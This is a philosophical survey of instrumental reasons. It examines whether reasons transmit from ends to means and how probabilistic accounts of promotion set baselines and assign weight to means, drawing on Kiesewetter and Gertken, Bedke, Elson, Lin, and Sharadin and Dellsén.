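In an example from Ryan Millsap, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenny has a reason to bake both a loaf of bread and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. He can't do that without baking a loaf, so he has a reason to bake a loaf. One way to bake a loaf is to bake a giant one that uses all the flour. The only doubtful step is from his reason to bake a loaf to a reason to bake the giant loaf. If that step is valid, he has a reason to do something that makes the cake impossible.

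Millsap also proves that two principles together imply that there is a reason to do everything. One is Weak Reasons Necessity. The other, Weak Reasons Sufficiency, is that a reason to achieve an end is some reason to take any sufficient means to it. Suppose you have a reason to post a letter, and consider any other action, such as burning it.

1. You can't post the letter without doing at least one of two things, posting it or burning it. Suppose that doing one or the other counts as a necessary means to posting it.
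2. By Weak Reasons Necessity, you have a reason to post it or burn it.
3. Burning it is sufficient for posting it or burning it.
4. By Weak Reasons Sufficiency, you have a reason to burn it.

The proof doesn't depend on burning, so the same steps would give you a reason to learn the tuba. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a similar problem arises for anyone who accepts both Ought Necessity and the matching principle that we ought to take any sufficient means to what we ought to achieve.

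The supposition in step 1 is the weak point, because posting-or-burning is not a means to posting on Setiya's definition of a necessary means. Schroeder gives a sensible explanation of why not in a note on Raz's principle. If you post the letter, you post it or burn it, but only because you post it. The disjunction is a by-product of the posting and doesn't help you post the letter. This blocks the proof, but it doesn't help Kenny, since baking a loaf really is part of baking a loaf and a cake.

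Kiesewetter and Gertken's formulation of Liberal Transmission deals with both by letting only final reasons pass to means. Your reason to buy your friend a present is instrumental, so it can't give you a reason to steal. The final reason is to make him happy, so we have to ask whether stealing from him or killing him would help to do that. Likewise, Kenny's reason to bake a loaf depends on his reason to bake both things, which we treat as final, and baking a giant loaf doesn't help him bake both. Even if posting-or-burning were a means to posting, the reason for it would be instrumental, so it wouldn't pass to any further means.

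We lose very little by adopting this rule. You can still have a reason to look up the dentist's number, since doing so itself helps you to avoid toothache. The rule excludes only the links that have stopped serving the final end. But it has no effect on the missile or the severed hand, because each serves a final reason directly.

### Less liberal principles

Kiesewetter and Gertken think we can do without Liberal Transmission. They propose other principles that go beyond necessary means but stop short of the missile:

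- Best Means Transmission: a final reason for an end yields a reason for whatever is a necessary part of every optimal sufficient means to it.
- Optimal Means Transmission: a final reason for an end yields a reason for whatever is a necessary part of at least one optimal sufficient means to it.
- Generic Instrumental Reason: a final reason for an end yields a reason to take means to it.

They don't define "optimal", but they explain what affects it. A good means secures the end effectively, doesn't waste the agent's resources, and fits well with the agent's other final reasons. An inefficient means can therefore be better than an efficient one that rules out something valuable.

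The first two principles differ in the case of the Talking Heads fan. Suppose that the best way for her to see the concert is to buy a ticket, and that two ticket counters are equally good. Best Means Transmission implies that she has a reason to buy a ticket, even if a friend might have a spare, because every best way of seeing the concert includes buying one. It doesn't imply that she has a reason to go to the left-hand counter, because some of the best ways involve the right-hand one. Optimal Means Transmission implies that she has a reason to go to each counter. Both principles also imply that she has a reason to take any necessary means, because every sufficient means includes the necessary ones.

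Neither principle gives the president a reason to launch while a pill is available. But both make the existence of a reason depend on what the alternatives are. Suppose two trains go to Oxford and one is slightly slower and more expensive. On these principles, you have a reason to catch the better train and none to catch the worse one. You gain a reason to catch the worse one only if somebody cancels the better one. Raz would say, plausibly, that the worse train always had something in its favour, though less than the better one.

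Generic Instrumental Reason is supposed to capture what is right in that thought. You have a reason to do something that will get you to Oxford. If you catch the slow train, you conform to that reason because the train will get you there, although you have no reason to catch the slow train specifically.

One might object that this brings back Liberal Transmission. If you have a reason to take a means to your end, and launching a missile is a way of taking one, then you seem to have a reason to launch it. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that this inference relies on Liberal Transmission or something very like it. Their formulation of Liberal Transmission wouldn't license the inference anyway, since the reason to take a means is itself instrumental.

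Rippon thinks Raz and others mistook a reason to do at least one of several things for a reason to do each of them. He traces the temptation to how we understand "or". If I say that you can have milk or lemon in your tea, you will understand that you can have milk and that you can have lemon, though not both. We read instructions to microwave or bake a ready meal the same way. So when we conclude that you have a reason to tell a clean joke or a racist one, because those are the ways of telling a joke, we hear this as a reason for each, although all that follows is a reason to make sure that you tell at least one.

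Rippon is probably right about the word "or", but Raz doesn't need to rely on it. He can argue directly that catching the slow train would satisfy your reason to be in Oxford, and that this counts in favour of catching it. To answer him, an opponent must show that we can explain everything we want to say about instrumental reasons without reasons for particular means. Kiesewetter and Gertken try to do this by answering three arguments for Liberal Transmission.

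### Whether we need a reason for every means

The simplest argument is that people plainly have reasons to take means that aren't necessary. Kiesewetter and Gertken can easily account for this. The chess player who would gain by losing has a reason to intend to lose, because that is surely part of every best way of losing. If there is a reason to count the sand, extra equipment that is part of every best way of counting it would pass the same test. The argument shows that we need a stronger principle than Weak Reasons Necessity, but several stronger principles don't go as far as Liberal Transmission.

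The next argument uses a means that is far from the best. Suppose someone on an island needs rescuing, and you could either reach her quickly by boat or swim for several exhausting hours. Swimming is a poor choice, but you seem to have more reason to swim than to do nothing. It is hard to see how that could be true if you had no reason to swim.

The underlying claim is that there is more reason to take some means than to take none, but Kiesewetter and Gertken limit it to cases in which nothing defeats the reason for the end and the reasons against the means are weaker than the reasons for the end. Without these limits the claim would be false, because there isn't more reason to launch the missile than to put up with the headache. Nor is there more reason to swim than not to if saving the stranger would prevent you from saving your own children on the mainland.

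They then argue that "more reason" has two meanings. Suppose you have promised to help Paul with his gardening, and you have a weaker reason to help George with his. But your former spouse will be at Paul's, and your meeting would cause so much trouble for everyone that you shouldn't go. On the broad reading, which counts everything for and against each action, you have more reason to help George. On the narrow reading, which compares only what speaks in favour of each action, you have more reason to help Paul, because you promised.

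On the broad reading, an action can be preferable without there being any reason for it. For example, there is more reason to touch your nose than to kill an innocent person, even if you have no reason to touch your nose. So if swimming is only preferable to doing nothing, it needs no reason of its own. Generic Instrumental Reason gives you a reason to take some means to the rescue, which is also a reason against taking none. Because this reason is stronger than the reasons against swimming, swimming is better than doing nothing.

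This explanation assumes that a reason for an action counts equally against any incompatible alternative, a principle that White attacked and Kiesewetter later restricted. The explanation still seems to work under the restriction, because Kiesewetter kept the principle for steps that are part of every best way of achieving an end, and doing something towards the rescue is part of every way of achieving it.

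On the narrow reading, the claim is that more counts in favour of swimming itself than in favour of doing nothing. Generic Instrumental Reason can't explain that. Kiesewetter and Gertken answer that nobody who doubts Liberal Transmission has to accept the claim. That seems right, because anyone who says, as is natural, that the stranger's danger counts in favour of swimming, and not just against standing on the beach, is already applying Liberal Transmission. Their reply succeeds here too, but only in showing that the example doesn't force them to change their minds.

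The last argument comes from Raz's remarks about choices that make sense. Betty moves to one city and not another because it has more cultural life, although modern dance is the only part of it she regularly takes an interest in. Her choice is intelligible, so Raz thinks that she acts for a reason, and that other people have the same reason whether or not they follow it. Broome objects, in discussing a related argument of Raz's, that an action can be intelligible when there is no reason for it, for example because the agent has a false belief. Kiesewetter and Gertken put that problem aside by considering only agents with no false beliefs, and reconstruct the argument like this:

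1. If someone takes a means because she is aware that it will help her to do what she has a final reason to do, she acts for a reason.
2. If awareness of some fact guides someone in such a way that she acts for a reason, that fact gives her a reason for the action.
3. So the fact that an action is a means to what she has a final reason to do gives her a reason for the action.

They reject the second premise. On their view, someone can act for a reason as long as her action is a way of doing something she has reason to do. Their best example is Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. The ass has a decisive reason to eat a pile of hay, but no decisive reason to eat the left-hand pile. It could still have acted on its decisive reason by eating the left-hand pile. They argue that if a decisive reason can guide an agent to an action she has no decisive reason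 to take, an ordinary reason can guide her to an action she has no reason to take.

That shows that we don't have to accept the argument for Liberal Transmission, but the comparison is imperfect. A defender can say that there is a good reason to eat the left-hand pile, namely that it's food, and that this reason fails to be decisive only because the other pile is food too. The ass would then be acting on a reason to eat the pile it ate. Kiesewetter and Gertken also mention the president, who would be launching the missile for a reason although there is no reason to launch it. But that example will persuade only people who already agree with them about the missile. Neither side has much of an advantage in this exchange.

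Their alternatives are least convincing when success is uncertain. Suppose the sea is rough, and the boat would reach the island nine times in ten but a swimmer only one time in ten. If a sufficient means has to guarantee its end, neither is sufficient, so Best Means Transmission and Optimal Means Transmission don't apply. Generic Instrumental Reason does apply, but it only supports taking some means or other, and swimming meets that description as well as taking the boat does. Kiesewetter and Gertken deliberately leave aside how much of a reason's weight reaches the means. Even so, the boat surely has more in its favour, because it is more likely to work. That is easier to say if there is a separate reason for each action, whose strength can vary with the chance of success.

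## Raising the probability of an end, and compared with what

Many philosophers think a means is an action that makes the end more likely, which would explain why there is more reason to take the boat than to swim. They understand promotion in the same way.

Elson, in *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability*, starts from a raffle. Rhys has a reason to win a new bike, there are 500 tickets, and he is first in the queue. If he buys n tickets, his chance of winning is n/500. Only buying all 500 would guarantee him the bike, but he clearly has more reason to buy 50 tickets than 5. If means are actions that raise the probability of an end, this is because buying 50 tickets raises his chance of winning more than buying 5 does.

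It is much harder to say what the action has to make the end more likely than. Sharadin states the general view as a template, with a gap for the answer. An action A promotes an end E if and only if:

P(E given A) > b

Here P(E given A) is the probability of E if the agent does A, and b is the baseline probability it has to exceed. Some of the philosophers who have tried to fill the gap write about desires or goals instead of ends, but the template is the same. Most of them don't say what kind of probability they mean. Bedke means objective probability, though he allows that an agent's own estimates may matter more when she is deliberating or when we are deciding whether to blame her.

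### Lucky shots and boxers' tells

One could doubt that a means has to raise the probability of its end. Suppose Ann is playing golf and wants a hole in one. She slices the ball, which normally makes a hole in one less likely than a clean shot would, but the ball goes in. The slice brought about her end, so it looks like a means that lowered the end's probability.

Bedke replies that it depends on what we take Ann's action to be. If it was slicing the ball in exactly the way she did, it made a hole in one very likely, or even certain on some theories of probability. But Bedke thinks a means has to be something the agent can control, and most golfers can't choose to slice a ball in exactly that way. If her action was just slicing the ball, it did lower the probability. But then, he argues, the case for saying it caused the hole in one is weaker, because few slices end that way.

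That last point is not very convincing, since the ball went in because she sliced it, however loosely we describe the slice. It might be better to say that the slice caused the hole in one but was never a means to it. Nobody advising Ann beforehand would have seen any reason for her to slice the ball. Bedke also argues that if the example did succeed, we would need one account of means for actions that cause their ends and another for the rest. He thinks it might be better to keep a single simple theory and accept its odd verdict in this case.

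Niko Kolodny's example of a boxer with a "tell" raises the opposite doubt, that an action could raise the probability of an end without being a means to it. The tell is a small movement the boxer makes whenever he is about to throw a punch. He is more likely to land a punch if he has just made the movement, but the movement is only a sign that a punch is coming. If he can't control it, it isn't an action of the relevant kind. To cover the case where he can, Bedke also requires that the end be more probable at least partly because of the action, which is true of throwing the punch but not of the tell.

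The requirement also bears on Newcomb's paradox, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. Taking one box is good evidence that the money is there, but it arguably doesn't help to make this so, and so on Bedke's view it may not be the best means to getting rich.

Kolodny deals with the boxer by requiring some probability that the action helps to bring about the end. Bedke thinks this gives the wrong result in the following case. A warhead is on its way, and an interceptor already in the air has an even chance of stopping it. You have time for one further step:

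- A second interceptor has an even chance of working if the first one misses. Firing it raises the overall chance of stopping the warhead to 0.75.
- An electromagnetic pulse has a 0.4 chance of disabling the warhead before the first interceptor arrives. Sending it raises the overall chance to 0.7.

You should fire the second interceptor. But it can help only if the first misses and the second hits, which has a probability of 0.25, while the pulse has a 0.4 probability of helping. If the strength of your reason depended on the probability of helping, you would have more reason to send the pulse. Bedke acknowledges that Kolodny may mean "helps to bring about" broadly enough to avoid this result.

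He also has a more general argument against adding conditions. Suppose a means had to both raise the probability of the end and have some further feature. Alice has two ends and must choose between two actions. The first action raises the probability of each end by 0.5 and has the feature for both. The second raises the probability of the first end by 0.5 and of the second by 0.99, but lacks the feature for the second end. Under this requirement, Alice would have more reason to choose the first action, although the second better serves what she ultimately has reason to care about.

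Stegenga (2012), in *Probabilizing the end*, objects that Kolodny's condition uses an opaque notion, bringing something about, to support a clear one, probability. The objection seems to apply to Bedke's "in virtue of" as well. Kolodny and Bedke both need a relation between action and end that probabilities alone don't supply. Bedke doesn't call this relation causation because he thinks that would be too restrictive.

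### Doing nothing, or doing something else

Bedke compares baselines using the example of a philosopher who wants to finish a paper. She has a 0.75 chance of finishing it if she stays at home, 0.5 if she goes to the park and 0.25 if she goes to the movies. The park is the interesting option, because it is worse for the paper than staying at home but better than the movies. Whether it is a means to finishing the paper depends on the baseline:

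| Baseline | Going to the park (A) is a means to finishing the paper (E) if and only if | Verdict on the park |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | P(E given A) > P(E given that she does nothing) | A means if doing nothing gives her less than an even chance |
| What would otherwise happen | P(E given A) > P(E given not-A) | A means if she would otherwise go to the movies, but not if she would otherwise stay at home |
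| The probability beforehand | A causes P(E) to be higher afterwards than before | A means if she was very likely to go to the movies, but not if she was very likely to stay at home |
| The average alternative | P(E given A) > the average of P(E given B) over every other available action B | Not a means, since 0.5 is exactly the average of 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Zero | P(E given A) > 0 | A means |
| The worst available action | P(E given A) > P(E given W), where W is the action that makes E least likely | A means, since 0.5 > 0.25 |

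Mark Schroeder proposed the first baseline in 2007. Daan Evers objected in 2009 that it is unclear what counts as doing nothing, and that on this view nobody could ever have a reason to do nothing. *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire* (Behrends and DiPaolo 2011) illustrates the second objection with a man called Austin, who will get what he wants if he does nothing and won't get it if he does anything else. He obviously has a reason to do nothing, but doing nothing can't make his success more likely than doing nothing does.

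Elson calls this the problem of the sticky baseline. If promoting an end means exceeding the baseline, there can never be a reason to stay at it. Schroeder also described his baseline as the status quo, and Bedke objects to that version for the same reason. Someone who is already taking the best means to her end should carry on, but carrying on wouldn't improve on the status quo.

One could reply that everything else Austin might do lowers his chances, so he has reasons against all of it and therefore has most reason to do nothing, even though he has no reason in favour of doing nothing. Elson thinks this might work as an account of how we ordinarily use the word "promote", but rejects it as an account of reasons.

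In 2006 Stephen Finlay compared the action with what would have happened if the agent hadn't done it, though he seems to have changed his view later. Behrends and DiPaolo's counterexample has shaped much of the later debate. In it, Debbie has three buttons in front of her. Buttons A and B each guarantee that she gets what she wants, and button C guarantees that she doesn't. She presses A, but if she hadn't, she would have pressed B. So pressing A made her success no more likely than it would otherwise have been, and on Finlay's view it didn't promote her desire.

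Behrends and DiPaolo find this incredible, because she did something that guaranteed her desire would be satisfied. They add that she has more reason to press A than to press C, and so must have some reason to press A. Their first objection is good enough without this inference, which is shakier than it looks, since an action like touching your nose can be preferable to a terrible alternative even if you have no reason to do it.

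The same problem can arise in Bedke's example of the philosopher writing a paper. Suppose she would have a 0.75 chance of success at a coffee shop, the same as at home, and she is going to the coffee shop. If she didn't go there, she would go to the movies, so going to the coffee shop is an excellent means. But if she didn't stay at home, she would go to the coffee shop, so staying at home is no means at all. The two options are equally good for the paper and differ as means only because each is compared with a different baseline.

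Even the worst option can turn out to be a means. If the philosopher would faint unless she went to the movies, and fainting would reduce her chance of finishing the paper to 0.15, then going to the movies helps her finish it. We could avoid this by comparing actions only with other actions, as Bedke suggests, because she can't choose to faint. But that doesn't solve the problem in the coffee shop case.

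He also considers comparing each action with refraining from it, with refraining treated as a separate option, but this fails too. Suppose she has a 0.75 chance of finishing whether she stays at home or refrains from staying at home, but a 0.5 chance if she goes to the park and 0.4 if she refrains from going. Then going to the park counts as a means and staying at home doesn't, even though staying at home gives her a better chance of finishing.

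### The probability beforehand

Eden Lin proposes that an action promotes an end if it makes the end more likely than it was before. This is intuitively appealing, but how likely an end is beforehand depends partly on what the agent is likely to do about it.

Sharadin uses an academic called Artie, who wants tenure, to show how much this matters. Artie has a 0.95 chance of getting it if he publishes regularly, 0.75 if he publishes sporadically and 0.001 if he never publishes. He is conscientious, so the probability that he will publish regularly is 0.88. The probability that he will publish sporadically is 0.1, and the probability that he won't publish is 0.02. His chance of tenure before he starts is therefore:

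(0.88 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.75) + (0.02 × 0.001) ≈ 0.911

If Artie then publishes sporadically, his chance of tenure falls to 0.75. On Lin's view, publishing sporadically doesn't promote his goal and even counts against it. But if he published nothing, he would have almost no chance of tenure. And if he had been lazy, and almost certain to publish nothing, the same publications would have promoted his goal.

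Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, describe a starker version, about a man training for a marathon. He is so likely to train regularly that his chance of finishing is about 0.856 beforehand. Sporadic training would give him a 0.2 chance, two hundred times the 0.001 chance he would have with no training, yet Lin's view still implies that sporadic training works against his finishing.

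Elson objects that reasons become "ephemeral" on this view. If Debbie has only buttons A and C and is certain to press A, her success is already certain, so pressing A doesn't promote it. Her reason to press A vanishes because she was sure to act on it. We then can't give the obvious explanation of her reliability, that she was certain to press A because she had a reason to. Lin doubts that anyone is ever certain to do something in this sense, but Elson replies that the debate relies on stipulated cases that are no less artificial.

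Kolodny made a similar objection, that the view implies the more likely you are to do something, the less reason you have to do it. Stegenga answers that only the reason that comes from this particular end gets weaker. Breathing hardly makes anyone more likely to get married, and nobody calls it an effective strategy for getting married, but people have plenty of other reasons to breathe. This is a fair point about breathing, but it doesn't resolve Debbie's case, because her only reason to press A is that it will get her what she wants.

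Stegenga prefers to measure means by a likelihood ratio, P(A given E) divided by P(A given not-E), where A is the action and E is the end. He counts an action as a means if the ratio is above 1. Suppose 80% of people who lose weight have been exercising, and so have 60% of people who don't. The ratio is about 1.3, so exercise counts as a means to losing weight.

As a test of what counts as a means, however, this is equivalent to the previous baseline, because the ratio is above 1 exactly when the action raises the end's probability above its prior. For Artie's sporadic publishing, the ratio is about 0.29, so it fails the test. Stegenga requires us to hold other relevant means fixed, and sporadic publishing passes if we hold fixed that Artie won't publish regularly. But it passes because we are no longer comparing it with regular publishing, and Lin could make the same adjustment without the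 ratio.

Coates (2014), in *An Actual-Sequence Theory of Promotion*, had earlier proposed comparing the end's probability after the action with its "antecedent intrinsic likelihood". He wanted to handle another case of Behrends and DiPaolo's, in which Julie presses a button that guarantees what she wants. Unknown to her, a man called Black would have made sure she got it if she hadn't pressed the button. Coates thinks Black can't affect whether pressing the button promoted her desire, because Black never does anything.

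He compares Julie's situation to a die roll. Suppose God would always keep a die rolling until it came up 3. A 3 is then guaranteed, but its intrinsic probability is still one in six, because God's plans are not a property of the roll. Likewise, Black's plans don't affect the intrinsic likelihood that Julie will get what she wants. She might not have pressed the button, so that likelihood was below 1, and pressing the button raised it.

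It is easier to say what is intrinsic to a die than what is intrinsic to a person's prospects. If Artie's conscientiousness counts as intrinsic, tenure was already likely and sporadic publishing makes it less likely. If it doesn't count, Coates needs a way to work out how likely tenure was with Artie's own tendencies left out. His example of finishing a book doesn't settle this. He says that working on it for eight hours a day makes finishing more likely than it would be without those eight hours, but that sounds like the comparison he meant to avoid, between doing the action and not doing it.

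### The average and zero

Averaging over the alternatives removes the agent's habits from the calculation, but the park then only narrowly fails to count as a means. If the chance of finishing the paper at home were 0.74 instead of 0.75, the average of the alternatives would drop to 0.495 and the park would become a means. Bedke thinks such a slight change in the best option shouldn't determine whether the park is a means.

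Elson considers a version that averages over all the available actions, including the one in question, and knows of nobody who defends it. If Rhys can buy any number of tickets from none to 500, the average gives him an even chance of winning, so on this version buying 10 tickets, or even 250, doesn't promote his goal. The average also depends on how finely we divide up the options. Suppose you could give a friend £100, £20 or £1 to spend on lottery tickets. Whether giving £20 beats the average could depend on whether you have two 50p pieces as well as a pound coin, because handing them over would count as another action and lower the average.

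Bedke and Stegenga both read Kolodny as setting the baseline at zero, so that an action counts as a means if it leaves any chance of achieving the end. Going to the park would then count as a means, but so would going to the movies. Bedke finds this inapt, especially if going to the movies would cut the philosopher's chances from 0.5 to 0.1 when staying at home would have raised them to 0.9. Stegenga points out that he will probably live past midnight even if he drinks a lot of whiskey and ends the evening in a bar fight, but the fight is hardly a means to living past midnight.

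Kolodny's other condition, that a means must help to bring about the end, would exclude the fight. Stegenga then wonders what the probability condition adds, since the other condition rules out all the bad cases.

### The worst available action

Bedke concludes that the baseline should be the same for every option and should be something the agent can do. He also thinks that whether an action is a means should depend on whether there are worse options, not better ones. He therefore compares each action with the worst one available. On this view, staying at home and going to the park are both means to finishing the paper, but going to the movies is not.

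Elson defends almost the same test under the name Minimal Probabilism. On this view, an action promotes an outcome if and only if the agent could do something else that would make the outcome less likely. This baseline is sticky too, but that matters little, because hardly anyone wants to say that the action that makes an end least likely promotes it.

On this view, Debbie promotes her desire by pressing A as long as she can press C, however unlikely she is to do so. If C is in a locked glass case, pressing A doesn't promote her desire, because she will get what she wants whatever she does. Elson accepts in general that an act doesn't promote an outcome that will happen whatever the agent does. For example, if Smith will die of old age before the end of the century, shooting him today doesn't promote his being dead by then, although it does promote his dying today.

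By the same reasoning, Julie doesn't promote her desire by pressing the button, because Black makes her success certain either way. Behrends and DiPaolo would object that pressing it guarantees her success. But anyone who knew about Black would tell Julie not to bother, which suggests that Elson is right about her reasons, however we define promotion.

The main cost of the view is that reasons become very cheap. Suppose you have $10,000 and want to have $20,000 in ten years, and your options are these:

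- Investing the money gives you a 0.7 chance.
- Putting it in a savings account gives you a 0.3 chance.
- Doing nothing gives you a 0.1 chance.
- Giving half of it to charity gives you a 0.05 chance.
- Giving all of it to charity gives you a 0.01 chance.

Minimal Probabilism implies that your desire to double your money gives you a reason to give half of it away, because you could have given it all away. Elson says that such reasons exist but are usually pointless or misleading to mention, much as Schroeder says about the reason to eat your car.

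To bring out the reason, Elson adds a second desire. You badly want to be on your old college's list of donors, and giving either half your money or all of it will put you there. You should clearly give half, and your wish to be richer explains why. This is a good example, but it most directly supports a reason to give half rather than all. Without that comparison, it is still hard to see how the wish to double your money is a reason to give half of it away.

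Bedke has a different worry about the view, and admits in a note that he is "conflicted" about it. On this view, whether an action is a means depends on what else the agent could do. If the cinema closes, going to the park becomes the worst thing the philosopher can do for her paper, so it stops being a means even though she would get just as much written there. If the cinema stays open but she could also throw her laptop into a lake, going to the movies becomes a means. The zero baseline doesn't have this problem, which is why Bedke ranks it a close second.

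It also matters how we describe the options. Suppose the philosopher would probably play video games if she stayed at home, so her chance of finishing the paper would be only 0.5. If she went to the park, she would be injured and would probably write the paper in hospital, so her chance would be 0.75. Going to the park then gives her a better chance than staying at home. But staying at home and working would guarantee that she finishes, so if the menu of options includes that as a single option, it beats the park. This is close to the dispute about Professor Procrastinate, who could accept the commission and write the review but probably won't. Bedke leaves open whether some menus are the right ones to use.

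### Promoting an end by doing one thing rather than another

Behrends and DiPaolo suggested in 2011 that promotion might not be a matter of probability at all. *Probabilistic promotion revisited*, from 2016, concludes that nobody had yet offered a satisfactory probabilistic account and that there were significant hurdles to providing one. Sharadin and Dellsén think that the earlier accounts went wrong in looking for a single baseline. They propose that an action promotes an end only in contrast with some other action:

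Doing A rather than B promotes E if and only if P(E given A) > P(E given B).

(They go on to replace probability with a measure of how well the world fits a desire, but keep the contrast.)

Going to the park promotes finishing the paper when compared with going to the movies, but not when compared with staying at home. Debbie promotes her desire by pressing A or B rather than C, but not by pressing A rather than B. For Artie, publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure when compared with never publishing, but not when compared with publishing regularly. Even Austin promotes his desire, by doing nothing rather than something. These verdicts all seem right, and none of them depends on what the agent was likely to do.

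The drawback is that an action can promote a goal only relative to some alternative. Sharadin and Dellsén treat "buying a raffle ticket promotes Rhys's goal" as shorthand for a comparison with an alternative determined by the conversational context. They think this alternative is usually not doing the action, which would explain why Finlay's baseline seemed natural.

It also brings back part of Finlay's problem. If Debbie hadn't pressed A she would have pressed B, so Sharadin and Dellsén accept that pressing A rather than not pressing it doesn't promote her desire. If someone says that pressing A promotes her desire, and means the usual contrast with not pressing it, the remark is false on their view. Sharadin and Dellsén can answer that anyone who has just heard about the three buttons will have C in mind. That may be so, but Elson is dissatisfied with an appeal to context, because it seems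 plain that Debbie promotes her desire.

Elson also argues that the main reason to accept contrasts was the failure of every fixed baseline, and that Minimal Probabilism removes this reason. But the two views are close. An action beats the worst option exactly when doing it rather than some other available action promotes the end. So someone who accepts contrastive promotion could also define non-contrastive promotion in Elson's way, and would then get all the easily obtained reasons that Elson's view gives. The disagreement is over whether being better than something else you could do is enough to give you a reason for the action itself.

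Justin Snedegar thinks that raising the probability of an end isn't enough to give a reason for an action. He treats reasons as contrastive, and holds that a reason for choosing an action from a set of options has to explain why that action serves some objective better than every other option in the set. Elson replies that this makes reasons far too scarce, since Rhys would have no reason to buy 499 tickets if he could buy 500.

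Snedegar rejects the more generous view because it allows one fact to count both for and against the same action, relative to the same objective. Elson accepts this consequence and tries to show that it is acceptable. Suppose you want the strongest coffee you can find. The bathroom has weak coffee, the study has fairly strong coffee and the kitchen has espresso. The coffee in the study is a reason to go there, given what is in the bathroom, but also a reason not to, given what is in the kitchen.

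Elson is probably right that this is not absurd. But the example makes sense because we know which room we are comparing the study with each time, and contrastive promotion makes that comparison explicit. It also means that the question of whether acquiring resources promotes an agent's goal has no answer until we say what the agent would be doing instead.

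## How much of the reason reaches the means

Suppose you want to be home by six and can take one of three routes. Timely will get you there by six but goes through an ugly part of town. Scenic is pretty but certain to make you late. Compromise is as pretty as Scenic and gives you an even chance of arriving by six. Schroeder (2007) argues in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* that your wish to be home by six gives you a reason to take Compromise, even though Timely would serve you better. If you also care about scenery, Compromise may be the best choice. Scenic can't be, because Compromise is equally pretty and might get you home in time.

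The argument works just as well if that chance is only one in a hundred. There is still a reason to take Compromise, but choosing it over Timely would make sense only if you cared a great deal about scenery. So we can know that there is a reason for an action without knowing anything about how strong that reason is.

### Bedke's formula

Bedke thinks the weight that passes to a means depends on how much the end matters and how much the action improves its chances:

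w = g × (P(E given A) − P(E given W))

Here w is the weight of the reason for the action A, g is the weight of the reason for the end E, and W is the available action that makes E least likely.

Suppose being home by six has a weight of 10. Scenic is the worst route for that purpose, so Timely inherits all 10, Compromise inherits 5 and Scenic inherits nothing. If a pretty drive has a weight of 6, Compromise beats Timely by 11 to 10. But if Compromise had only a 1% chance of getting you home by six, it would inherit 0.1, and the pretty drive would need a weight of more than 9.9 for Compromise to be the best choice.

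On this formula, a means never inherits more than g, and it inherits all of g only if it guarantees the end and the worst available action rules the end out. This limit helps defenders of Liberal Transmission a little, since a president's reason to cure a mild headache with a nuclear missile could be no weightier than the reason to cure the headache. The formula also implies that a necessary means can inherit very little. You can't win a lottery without buying a ticket, but buying one inherits only a tiny part of the reason to win. Similarly, Professor Procrastinate has only a weak inherited reason to accept his commission.

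The route example adds the weights from two ends, dinner and music, which are easy to achieve together. Bedke warns that adding weights may not always work. Staying at home might raise your chance of finishing a paper by 0.5 and your chance of grading your students' work by 0.5, although you are unlikely to do both. But this is a problem only if achieving both ends is worth more or less than the sum of their separate values, because expected values add up even when the ends compete. Bedke also raises a more serious worry, that some ends may not belong on the same scale. For example, he suggests that some reasons against an action may work as limits on what we may do rather than as weights to trade off against others.

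### The interceptor and the pulse

In Bedke's missile-defence case, his formula favours firing the second interceptor over sending the electromagnetic pulse. If the strength of a reason is instead proportional to the chance of helping to bring about the end, which is the relation Kolodny requires of a means, the ranking reverses:

| Option | Chance of stopping the warhead | Weight on Bedke's formula | Weight in proportion to the chance of helping |
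|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing more | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire the second interceptor | 0.75 | 0.25g | 0.25g |
| Send the pulse | 0.7 | 0.2g | 0.4g |

The two columns of weights differ only for the pulse, because it reaches the warhead first. The pulse works four times in ten, but in half of those cases the first interceptor would have hit anyway, so the pulse changes the outcome two times in ten. The second interceptor changes the outcome whenever it works, because it can help only if the first one misses. Sending the pulse instead of the second interceptor would therefore make you more likely to be the one who stops the warhead, even though it would lower the chance that the warhead is stopped at all.

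If all that matters is stopping the warhead, Bedke is surely right that you should fire the interceptor. You might instead care about being the one who stops it, but that would be a different end, and his formula would then favour the pulse too, by 0.4 to 0.25.

Kolodny may mean "helping to bring about" so broadly that an action helps whenever it makes the end more probable. That would remove any disagreement about which actions are means, but it wouldn't give the right ranking. Both steps are certain to make success more probable, so both would be certain to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts setting up preconditions and removing obstacles as ways of bringing something about, but this doesn't solve the problem either, because if the first interceptor hits, the second hasn't contributed in any of these ways.

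The conflict disappears on a narrower reading, where an action helps only if the end wouldn't have come about without it. The pulse then has a 0.2 chance of helping and the second interceptor has a 0.25 chance, which are Bedke's figures. But Kolodny has a reason to resist this reading. In his example, as Stegenga describes it, Helga wants to get into her house and would use the back door if she didn't use the front, and vice versa. On the narrower reading, neither door would help her get in, but Kolodny finds it odd to conclude that she has no reason to use the back door.

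Kolodny could keep a broad condition for what counts as a means and measure the strength of the reason in some other way. This seems the best option for him, but it concedes Bedke's main point that the chance of helping is the wrong measure of strength.

The choice of baseline matters much less here than it does to whether an action counts as a means. With a baseline of zero, the three options would have weights of 0.5g, 0.75g and 0.7g, and the interceptor would still beat the pulse by 0.05g. But the reason to fire the interceptor would be only about 7% stronger than the reason to send the pulse, compared with 25% stronger on Bedke's baseline. We should therefore be wary of claims that one instrumental reason is a particular number of times stronger than another.

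### Means to what will happen anyway

Half of the pulse's successes would have happened without it. Bedke discusses an argument from Lin's *Simple Probabilistic Promotion* (2018) about an action whose successes would all have happened without it. Pressing a button would cause what you want, but you will get it even if you do nothing. If pressing it also gives you an electric shock, you should not press it, however mild the shock is.

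*Against the "Sufficiency Principle" of Agential Promotion* (2015), a blog post whose argument Lin's paper adopted, applies the point to Julie, whose desire Black will satisfy if she doesn't press her button. A reason must have some weight, so it must be able to outweigh some weaker consideration against it. Julie's supposed reason to press the button couldn't outweigh anything, since the slightest drawback to pressing it would make it better to let Black act. Her supposed reason therefore has no weight and isn't a reason. The same argument rules out a reason to use the doctor's second drug, which relieves the pain only by taking over from the first.

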